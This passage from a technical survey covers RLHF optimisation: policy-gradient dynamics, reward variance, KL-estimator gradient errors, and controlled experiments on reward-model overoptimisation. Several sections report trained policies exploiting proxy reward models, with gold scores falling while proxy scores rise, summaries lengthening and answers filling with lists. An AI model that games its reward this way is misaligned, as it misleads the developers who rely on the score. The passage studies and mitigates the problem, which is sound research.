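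PPO-ptx and the demonstration loss both raise the policy's likelihood of fixed text. PPO-ptx uses pretraining passages, and the demonstration loss usually uses preferred responses from the dataset. Neither term measures how likely the policy's own responses are under the reference model. In the three-answer example, where the reference probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a demonstration loss on answer C pulls the policy towards an answer with a reference log-likelihood of −2.30, well below the reference model's average of −0.90, while a demonstration loss on answer A pulls it towards an answer with a reference log-likelihood of −0.51.

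## Whether gradient training reaches the optimum

Gradient training can stop far short of the RLHF optimum, and many implementations do not follow the gradient of the stated objective. The update strengthens responses in proportion to how often the policy already generates them, so a good response that it almost never generates gains probability very slowly. Some widely used code also differentiates the KL penalty incorrectly, and some developers leave the penalty out. The trained policy therefore depends on the starting model, the code and the stopping time, as well as on the reward and β.

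### The policy-gradient update

A policy's mean reward is the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all responses. The gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y), so the gradient of the mean reward is an average over the policy's own responses:

∇E[r(y)] = E[ (r(y) − b) · ∇log π(y) ]

Here b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the mean reward. Probabilities sum to one, so E[∇log π(y)] is zero. Subtracting the baseline therefore makes estimates from small samples less noisy without changing the average. In practice, the algorithm estimates the average from a batch of responses, and the probability of a response outside the batch changes only through parameters it shares with the sampled ones.

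To see what this does to rare responses, suppose each response has its own adjustable score θ(y), with π(y) proportional to exp(θ(y)). This is a tabular policy. The expected change in θ(y) is proportional to

π(y) · ( r(y) − E[r] )

Under gradient training, the rate at which an answer's score changes is proportional to π(y), a factor that doesn't appear in the covariance rule for the exact optimum. In the earlier example, answers A, B and C had reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At the exact optimum, weakening the penalty at first raises log π(C) three times as fast as log π(B). Under gradient training, the scores of B and C both start rising at a rate of 0.15, because C's reward is three times as far above the mean but the policy samples it only a third as often.

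The delay is severe for very rare responses. Suppose a good response has a reward of 1 and starts with probability p, and all other responses are treated as a single alternative with a reward of 0. Measuring training time as steps multiplied by the learning rate, the good response takes about 1/(2p) units to reach a probability of 50%. That is about 500 units when p is one in a thousand and 500,000 when p is one in a million. With batches of 512 responses, a one-in-a-million response first appears after about 2,000 batches on average, if its probability stays the same.

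Gradient training of a tabular policy eventually reaches the optimum, though it may be slow. With the KL penalty, the expected change in θ(y) is proportional to π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − J(π)], which is zero for every response only at the tilted distribution. A real network shares parameters between responses, so its training can settle elsewhere. Sharing can also help, because training on common responses may make a rare one more probable.

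### Reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how the reward model affects the speed of training. It defines reward variance as the variance of the reward model's scores across the policy's responses to a prompt. This equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently drawn responses, so it is low when the responses the policy usually writes all score about the same.

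By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the gradient of the mean reward is no longer than √Var(r) times the root-mean-square length of ∇log π(y). Low reward variance therefore means a small gradient. Earlier work had already proved that the gradient vanishes for language models in this case, but that left open whether it might grow quickly once training began. Razin and colleagues show that it cannot, because the higher derivatives of the objective vanish too. Their theorem states that raising the mean of any reward by a fixed amount takes at least

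constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The constant depends on the size of the increase, the maximum length of a response, how strongly the network's outputs react to its parameters, and β. The theorem covers the true reward as well as the proxy, and the reward model's accuracy does not appear in its statement. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

The bound can be far below the actual training time. In the example with one good response, the reward variance is about p, the probability of that response. If p is one in a million, the bound is only 100 times the constant, while the actual time is about 500,000.

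Accuracy instead measures how often the reward model ranks two responses in the right order. Scoring the three answers 0, 0.01 and 0.02 instead of 0, 1 and 2 keeps every ranking correct but makes the gradient 100 times smaller. For tabular policies, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can raise the true reward quickly. The inaccurate model only has to score one truly good response far above the rest. Training then takes time proportional to 1/p, where p is that response's starting probability. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

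The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose two reward models each give a high score to one good response and the same low score to everything else, but the two good responses differ. A policy that sometimes writes the first response learns quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second, and the reverse holds for a policy that sometimes writes the second. A leaderboard that gives reward models a single ranking for all policies cannot reflect this.

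Low reward variance also affects the optimum itself. Dividing all rewards by 100 changes the exact optimum in the same way as multiplying β by 100, so even a perfect optimiser would stay closer to the reference model. Some algorithms undo part of this effect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares several responses to the same prompt and divides their rewards by the group's standard deviation. This cancels any uniform shrinking of the rewards, but if every response in the group scores the same, the reward still gives no signal.

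### Experiments on reward variance

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia 2.8B after supervised fine-tuning on AlpacaFarm. They used ArmoRM, an open reward model, as the true reward in place of human judgement. They then trained five proxy reward models on ArmoRM's labels for prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, varying how many prompts had responses from the policy rather than from the dataset. A sixth reward model ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together. They normalised the reward models to a common scale before comparing them.

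| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

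They then trained the policy for six passes over the prompts with RLOO, a policy-gradient method whose baseline for each response is the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes, training on a proxy worked better than training directly on ArmoRM. With longer training, the proxies' gains in true reward levelled off sooner and could reverse. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence.

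After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both kinds of responses, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These figures come from very few reward models. Among the five proxies, variance also rose with accuracy on the policy's own responses, so the correlation cannot separate their effects. The squeezed reward model is better evidence because squeezing changed the gaps between scores but not the rankings.

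In a second experiment, they trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. The reward model that gave the highest true reward differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise accordingly. High variance makes the reward model's score rise faster during training, whether or not that score is accurate.

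### The starting model and exploration

A faster optimiser can't learn from a good response until something generates it. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) distinguish the number of responses that someone must score from the number that the algorithm must generate. They assume that the optimal policy belongs to a family of tilted distributions whose log-ratios to the reference model are linear in d features. The algorithm learns a response's features only by sampling that response.

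The coverage coefficient C of the optimal policy relative to the reference model measures the starting model. It is at most exp(R/β) when rewards lie between 0 and R. Earlier work had shown that online DPO can need about C scored responses, because it relies on sampling good ones by chance. Algorithms that deliberately explore can succeed with a number that grows only as d², but nobody has shown how to run them in a reasonable time.

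Foster and colleagues prove that some exponential cost is unavoidable in the worst case. With rewards in a range of 1 and enough features (d of at least 1/β³), an algorithm must either score at least an eighth of all possible responses or generate a number of responses of order

min( exp(1/(2β)), C )

The first term is about 22,000 at β = 0.05 and about 70 billion at β = 0.02. In the proof, the learner must find one good response that the reference model rarely writes. It can search the parameter space for a policy that writes this response, which takes exponentially many attempts in d, or sample from the reference model until the response appears. The bound applies even to algorithms that can sample from any policy in the family.

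Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, avoids scoring exponentially many responses but still has to generate exponentially many. It first draws many pairs of responses from the reference model and requests scores only when the difference between a pair's features points in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. It then repeatedly fits a reward model, tilts the reference model towards high predicted rewards and scores samples from the result, ignoring predictions in poorly covered directions. The number of scored responses grows polynomially in d and 1/β and depends on C only through logarithms. The number of generated responses is proportional to C, and even the finished policy needs about C draws from the reference model for each answer.

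Foster and colleagues also prove that methods without this extra generation, which only change the training objective and explore with ordinary policies from the family, cannot match these guarantees in polynomial time. Under the stronger assumption that a token-by-token model can represent the optimal policy, an algorithm can explore one token or passage at a time. This reduces the computation further, because it then depends on coverage of single tokens. For a 100-token answer in which each correct token has a probability of one half, sampling whole answers succeeds about once in 10³⁰ attempts, while sampling token by token takes about two attempts per token.

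These lower bounds apply when ordinary responses give no clue to a hidden one, and real tasks may be easier. Foster and colleagues cite studies in which existing models already cover good answers to tasks of interest. But the result gives reference likelihood a role that the objective alone does not, because among responses with equally high rewards, training first finds those the starting model already writes most often.

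### How the KL penalty enters the update

Developers cannot sum over all possible texts, so they estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses. For a response y drawn from the policy, let δ = π_ref(y)/π(y). Three estimates are common:

- k1 = −log δ
- k2 = ½ · (log δ)²
- k3 = δ − 1 − log δ

The average of k1 is the KL divergence by definition. k3 has the same average if the policy can produce everything the reference model can, because δ then averages to one. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative, and it is less noisy when the two models are close. The average of k2 only approximates the divergence.

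A good estimate of a quantity does not automatically have the right gradient. By the product rule, and because E[∇log π(y)] is zero, the gradient of the divergence is

∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) · ∇log π(y) ]

PPO treats k1 as a fixed number and subtracts β · k1 from the reward. The policy-gradient update then multiplies this term by ∇log π(y), which gives this formula. GRPO instead adds β · k3 to the loss and differentiates it directly. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that k2 in the loss has the same gradient as k1 in the reward, but k3 in the loss does not.

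The two-response example from the start shows how large the errors can be. The reference model gives each response a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The table lists the average gradient of each version of the penalty with respect to the log-odds of the first response. The correct value is 0.198. A positive value means the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

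| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.198 | 0 |
| k2 | −0.101 | 0.198 |
| k3 | −0.202 | 0.400 |

If the k1 estimate of the KL penalty is in the loss, the reference model drops out of the gradient. The penalty's expected gradient is then E[∇log π(y)], which is zero, so the penalty adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference model. If the k3 estimate is in the reward, the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference model.

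Both k3 results follow from the average gradient. With k3 in the loss, each response's gradient ∇log π(y) is multiplied by 1 − δ, and the average is the gradient of the reversed divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π). With k3 in the reward, the average is the correct gradient minus that of the reversed divergence. These two gradients nearly cancel close to the reference model, and further away the reversed one can dominate. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) points out that adding k3 to both the reward and the loss recovers the correct gradient. The two k3 entries in the table do sum to 0.198.

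The coefficient 1 − δ is close to the correct one, −log δ, only when δ is near 1. When a response is 1,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, the correct coefficient is 6.9, but k3 in the loss gives 0.999. When it is 1,000 times less probable, the correct coefficient is −6.9, but k3 gives −999. Training mostly samples responses that are more probable under the policy, so the penalty usually looks weak, with occasional very large corrections.

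Using k3 in the loss also changes the destination. If every answer is a single token, the optimum with the reversed divergence is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · β / (c − r(y))

where c makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-answer example at β = 1, this gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48, compared with 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 under the RLHF objective. Mean reward is higher, at 1.21 instead of 1.06, and mean reference log-likelihood is lower, at −1.54 instead of −1.39. So the same β gives a different trade-off between reward and likelihood.

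In longer responses, another error arises if the loss differentiates each token's estimate separately. An early token can lead to text on which the policy and the reference model differ greatly. The full gradient includes that token's effect on the later divergence, but the gradient of this loss omits it. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that some open-source projects ignore this sequential effect and compute a partial gradient at best. Liu and colleagues prove their equivalence for a whole response treated as one action, so computing k2 token by token and putting it in the loss does not give the full gradient either.

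*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a hybrid KL estimator that takes its value from k3 and its gradient from k2. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, claims that nearly every GRPO implementation gets the KL gradient wrong and recommends putting k1 in the reward until libraries fix the error.

### Does the wrong gradient matter?

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, on mathematics problems with β = 0.5. With k1 in the loss, training was almost the same as without a penalty, as the theory predicts. Both k2 and k3 in the loss limited how far the policy moved from the reference model, but k2 kept it closer than k3 did, and rewards varied less with k2.

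Shah and colleagues ran larger tests with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, also on mathematics, with β from 0.05 to 1. Putting k1 in the loss made several runs unstable, probably because of the added noise. Putting k3 in the reward led to complete or partial collapse at every β. The other two versions, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, were stable.

At β = 0.05, the correct version, k1 in the reward, did better than k3 in the loss. Its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on university-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. However, the same β does not hold the policy equally close to the reference model in both versions, so some of the difference could come from the strength of the restraint rather than from the error in the gradient.

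In both studies a program checked the answers, so the reward was much more reliable than a model of human preferences. The studies show that the choice of estimator affects training, but they don't show how it affects overoptimisation of a learned reward.

### Clipping and outdated samples

PPO usually makes several updates on one batch, so the policy π soon differs from π_old, the version that generated the responses. PPO corrects for this by weighting each response y by ρ = π(y)/π_old(y). It also clips ρ, typically token by token, which removes the incentive to push a probability further once ρ leaves a narrow range around 1.

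*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu et al.) explains that this clipping keeps the policy near its current version, whereas the KL penalty keeps it near the starting model. Clipping can't replace the penalty because small changes compound across batches. If a token's probability rises by 20% with each batch, it is 38 times as high after 20 batches.

When the penalty is part of the reward, it gets the same weighting and clipping as the reward. Liu and colleagues note that implementations usually omit this weighting when the penalty is in the loss, which biases the gradient even for k2. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine what weighting each version needs in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*. For the divergence of single tokens, multiplying k3 by ρ before differentiating gives the correct gradient. Weighting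 whole responses correctly is harder, because the product of hundreds of token ratios is extremely noisy.

Some code clips the KL penalty itself. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) describes an AlpacaFarm implementation that replaces negative values of the KL estimate with zero, which reduces noise but biases the estimate. In the two-response example, clipping k1 this way raises the estimated divergence from 0.37 to 0.53 nats but reduces the penalty's gradient from 0.198 to 0.053. The clipping removes the objective's reward for restoring responses that the policy has made too rare. The clipping in the bound by Tang and colleagues affects only an evaluation score, not training.

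### Training with little or no penalty

In the online discussion of Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian argument, one commenter replied that well-tuned PPO can work without the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, but a real run may stop long before reaching that optimum. A small learning rate, clipping and a limited number of steps can keep the policy near the reference model.

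In one idealised case, stopping early is exactly equivalent to a KL penalty. Natural policy gradient is a method that corrects for the way parameters map to probabilities. For a tabular policy, it removes the factor π(y) from the update, so each score changes at the rate r(y) − E[r]. After training without a penalty for time t, the policy is proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp( t · r(y) )

This is the tilted distribution with β = 1/t. Razin and colleagues note that the method is impractical for large language models because it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter.

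Ordinary gradient training takes a different path but can end up near the RLHF optimum. In the three-answer example, training a tabular policy without a penalty until its mean reward is 1.06 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.22, 0.50 and 0.28. The KL divergence is 0.33 nats, compared with 0.30 at the RLHF optimum with the same reward. The mean reference log-likelihood is −1.36, slightly above the optimum's −1.39, because gradient training puts more probability on B, which is more common than C. If training continues, the probability of C eventually approaches 1 and the log-likelihood falls towards −2.30.

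Training on its own samples may also keep the policy closer to the reference model than supervised training would. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) claims that a model forgets less of what it could already do under online reinforcement learning. A small example shows one possible reason. Suppose a task has two correct answers, with reference probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and a wrong answer with a probability of 0.7. The closest policy that is always correct keeps the two correct answers in their original 2:1 ratio, at a divergence of 1.20 nats from the reference. Supervised training on demonstrations of the rarer answer ends at 2.30 nats. Tabular policy-gradient training reaches 99% correct at 1.35 nats, and the policy puts 93% of its probability on the more common answer. It stays fairly close to the reference model, but not as close as possible, and it loses variety among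 correct answers.

Evidence from real runs is mixed. Ziegler and colleagues' policy produced gibberish without a KL penalty, because its reward model could not score such text reliably. This danger is smaller when a program checks the answers, and Shah and colleagues found that lower β gave better results. Liu and colleagues report that DAPO, a recent method for rule-based rewards, drops the KL penalty to improve performance. ProRL, which trains for longer, keeps the penalty but weakens its total effect by periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy.

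A penalty can also help for reasons unrelated to a faulty reward. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on an arithmetic puzzle, using responses from versions of the policy up to 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a penalty with a weight of only 0.005 stabilised it, whether applied as k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. This suggests that omitting the penalty is safer when training on-policy than when training on outdated samples.

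### Guarantees when training misses the optimum

When training stops early, the policy's shortfall on the objective still equals β · KL(π ‖ π*). Developers cannot calculate this shortfall from the training score because they cannot compute the normalising constant Z. Without a KL penalty, or with the k3 estimator in the loss, training no longer targets the tilted distribution for the chosen β.

Several earlier guarantees do not apply to a policy trained without the penalty. One is the limit of exp(R/β) on how much more probable a response can become. Another is Wu and colleagues' guarantee for greedy sampling, which relies on that limit and on computing the exact optimum in every round. The third is the set of fast rates, which hold only for runs that optimise the penalised objective.

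The square-root bound and Laidlaw and colleagues' bound still hold, because they do not depend on how a policy was trained. To use them, one must measure how far the finished policy has moved from the reference policy, since this cannot be inferred from β. The KL divergence can be estimated by averaging k1 or k3 over fresh samples, even though k1 fails as a loss.

Failing to reach the optimum can also prevent harm. In the earlier example, the reference model writes a harmful response once in a million draws, while the exact optimum at β = 0.5 writes it 98.5% of the time. If the response's probability stays at one in a million during training, a run that draws 100,000 responses has less than a 10% chance of sampling it. This protection weakens with longer training or better exploration, and may fail if the network learns a common habit that makes the harmful response more likely.

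## Controlled experiments with a known true reward

When researchers can calculate the true reward, they usually find that optimising a learned proxy raises the true reward at first and lowers it later. Larger reward models, more comparisons, fresh data and ensembles delay or reduce the decline. If reward-model errors were unrelated to quality and extreme errors were rare, the true reward would not decline, so at least one of these assumptions fails in the experiments where it does.

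### The gold-reward design

Tracking true quality throughout a training run would take many human comparisons, because checkpoints differ only slightly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the labellers with a large "gold" reward model, whose score counts as the true reward. The policy generates pairs of responses, the gold model picks the better one, and the researchers train smaller proxy reward models on these choices. They then optimise the policy against a proxy and record both the proxy and gold scores.

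The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the policy usually had 1.2 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers held out a tenth of them for testing. They shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero, and measured gold scores in standard deviations.

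One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", which they answered by best-of-n with a 12-million-parameter proxy. The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Scores on a single prompt are erratic, and the trends appear only in averages over many prompts. The gold model is also fallible, since it scored the pothole above the sponge.

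### The fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues fitted one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning, each with two coefficients. They call the second coefficient β, but it is unrelated to the penalty weight, so the formulas below call the two coefficients a and b.

| Method | Gold score | Divergence at the peak | Peak gold score | Divergence at which the whole gain is lost |
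|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d · (a − b·d) | (a/2b)² | a²/(4b) | 4 times the peak's |
| Reinforcement learning | d · (a − b·log d) | exp(2a/b − 2) | b · exp(a/b − 1) | 7.4 times the peak's |

The coefficient a sets how fast the gold score rises, and b sets how strongly it bends back down. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted the scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They chose the form of the reinforcement-learning curve by trial and error. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot hold for very small divergences, where it would break the square-root bound on reward gains.

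Reinforcement learning with PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Best-of-n achieves nearly the largest proxy gain possible at a given divergence, whereas PPO can also change the policy in ways that affect neither score. KL divergence is therefore a poor scale for comparing the two methods. They looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although PPO started with a larger gap between the two scores and reached a higher gold peak.

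### Reward-model size, data and the KL penalty

With 90,000 training comparisons, larger proxies gave higher gold scores and smaller declines. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a worked for every proxy size, while b fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. A small drop in b can greatly increase the divergence at which the gold score peaks. If a is three times b, for example, cutting b by 10% nearly doubles that divergence.

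More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons barely helped. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes reduced it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher gold score.

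Gao and colleagues' most surprising result is that, at a given divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than policies trained without one, but no better gold scores. Theory predicts the higher proxy scores, but all of the extra proxy reward was error. The penalty affected the gold score only by stopping its movement earlier, much as ending the run sooner would have. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings, and they used no penalty in their other reinforcement-learning runs.

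A penalty can still prevent the true reward from declining if it stops the policy near the peak, but developers have to know where the peak is.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows the same rise and fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same log-ratios. They tested each method with seven values of β. Instead of a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries to the ones in the dataset.

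For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Runs with a weak KL penalty typically did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and its win rate began to fall almost immediately, while the win rate of the 6.9-billion model trained with IPO fell little or not at all. Penalising long summaries changed the shape of the curve but did not remove the decline, so the models exploited other features besides length.

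Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Their best-of-n curve, a quadratic in d, the square root of the divergence, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning curve. The data therefore confirm that the win rate rises and then falls as d increases, but they aren't enough to distinguish between the two formulas.

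The same experiments also bear on whether falling likelihood does harm. DPO often makes the preferred answers in the dataset less probable. If developers have already fine-tuned the reference model on those answers, the answers resemble samples from that model, and the average of log(π/π_ref) over them is roughly −KL(π_ref ‖ π). This is never positive, so almost any move away from the reference model lowers the average. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates improved as the average fell, up to a point, and then got worse as it fell further.

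### Reward-model ensembles

If different reward models make different mistakes, a policy should find it harder to exploit several at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five proxies on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. They combined the five scores in three ways:

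- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises disagreement

The policy was Pythia 1.4B, and the gold model had 7 billion parameters. In some runs, 25% of the labels were flipped to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n and 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single proxy, and by about 75% with noisy labels. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance among its members prevented any decline in the gold score up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. With the plain mean, the gold score still declined when labels were noisy, because one member that greatly overrates a response can raise the average.

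PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious methods reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without visibly lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, preventing the decline required a weight of 0.2, and the final gold score was much lower. This suggests that combining ensembles with the penalty works better than using the penalty alone.

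Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained Google's T5 model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. The 25 resulting models at each size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

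Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero, because each model's zero point is arbitrary and scores from different models would otherwise not be comparable.

Ensembles were more robust if their members came from different pretraining runs. In a summarisation test using best-of-n and the largest reward models, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% for one whose members also differed in pretraining.

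But no ensemble could correct a mistake that all its members made. After RLHF with an ensemble, about half of a chat model's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of the responses in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer stretches of the original. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both preferences. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers. The members of an ensemble tend to give different scores near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but they can all extrapolate in the same wrong way on text far from those examples.

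The gold-reward design may partly explain why the two studies differ. If a gold model gives higher scores to lists, a policy that writes more of them gets a higher true reward by definition. Coste and colleagues could therefore detect only the errors that the proxies did not share with the gold model. Eisenstein and colleagues could look for changes that people would regard as faults.

### Stopping at a target reward

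Developers can also stop at a chosen proxy score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of constrained PPO, a method that Moskovitz and colleagues introduced in 2023. Developers first do a trial run without a KL penalty to find the proxy score at which the gold score peaks. They then do a second run that minimises KL divergence while requiring the model to reach that proxy score. The algorithm enforces this requirement with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the reward that grows while the score is below the target and shrinks when it is above.

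With exact optimisation, this method cannot produce a better policy than the ordinary KL penalty. Among all policies with a given mean reward, the one with the lowest KL divergence is the tilted distribution that the KL penalty gives when β is 1 divided by the final multiplier. The constraint replaces the search for a good β with a search for a good target. Finding that target requires gold scores. In a real project, people would have to judge the responses from the trial run, possibly again for each new reward model, because the peak depends on the proxy's size and training data.

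### When a more accurate reward model gives a worse policy

Developers usually choose reward models by their accuracy on held-out comparisons. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence to support this practice. Under best-of-n, proxies with the same held-out loss gave similar gold scores, regardless of their size and training data. Those proxies ranged from near chance to good, but accuracy has been a much poorer guide among reward models of similar quality.

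Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained small T5 models to answer factual questions, with separate rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness. They saved reward models at many stages of training, so their accuracy varied (from 44% to 70% for completeness). For all three rewards and all three policy sizes, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model, not the most accurate one.

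This result is weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues scored the policies with three other reward models, whose accuracies were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%. The most accurate proxies reached 69%, 77% and 70%, so the scoring models were hardly more accurate than the proxies being tested. The most accurate proxy was also compared with every other checkpoint, so even if accuracy made no difference, noise would usually put one of the others first.

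Razin and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not reliably produce better policies. Their own experiment with squeezed scores is more convincing because it used a known true reward, and it points to low reward variance as the cause. Chen and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. For relevance, the reward model that produced the best policy gave more varied scores than the most accurate one, but for factuality it gave less varied scores.

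Accuracy predicts policy quality even less well for DPO, where the policy serves as its own reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between how well a DPO or SLiC policy classified preferences and how often its summaries won. They found a weak relation for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

### Repeated rounds of RLHF

To keep the reward model reliable as the policy changes, developers can collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the effect. If k rounds cover a total distance d in equal steps and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score is

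d · (a − b·log d + b·log k)

Fresh data then adds b · d · log k to the gold score. The formula implies that the highest attainable gold score is proportional to k, because each round can repeat the first round's gain.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters, and the same 7-billion-parameter gold model as Coste and colleagues. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank from round to round. After the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero at divergences above about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive. However, the gains also shrank, and most methods improved little after the third round, contrary to the formula.

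The best approach was to train each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restart the policy from the supervised model. This combines the benefit of fresh data with that of more data, since the last reward model had four times as many comparisons as the first. The starting amount was also below the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons at which Gao and colleagues' proxies began to learn. Another variant of the experiment separated the two effects by training reward models only on the newest 1,000 comparisons. These models also did much better than the first-round model, so the source of the comparisons mattered as well as their number.

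Restarting the policy each round was important. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised in the first two rounds and its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two. By then its outputs had become too similar for the optimiser to learn much from them. Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that the policy continues from round to round, but it describes short rounds and is no use for correcting a policy that has already overoptimised. Averaging the last policy with its starting point recovered some of the lost performance, though not in the runs that had overoptimised most.

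### How much data supports how much optimisation

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their model has a pool of possible responses with independent, normally distributed rewards of standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes any given response a suitable answer with probability p. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, they prove that

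gain in true reward ≤ σ · √( 2 · min[ K, log(1 + 2pM) ] )

The first limit is the square-root bound. The second comes from the number of responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and if a fraction p of them suit a given prompt, that leaves about 2pM. The data contain no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The highest of m normal draws is at most about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. This implies that the useful divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more nats.

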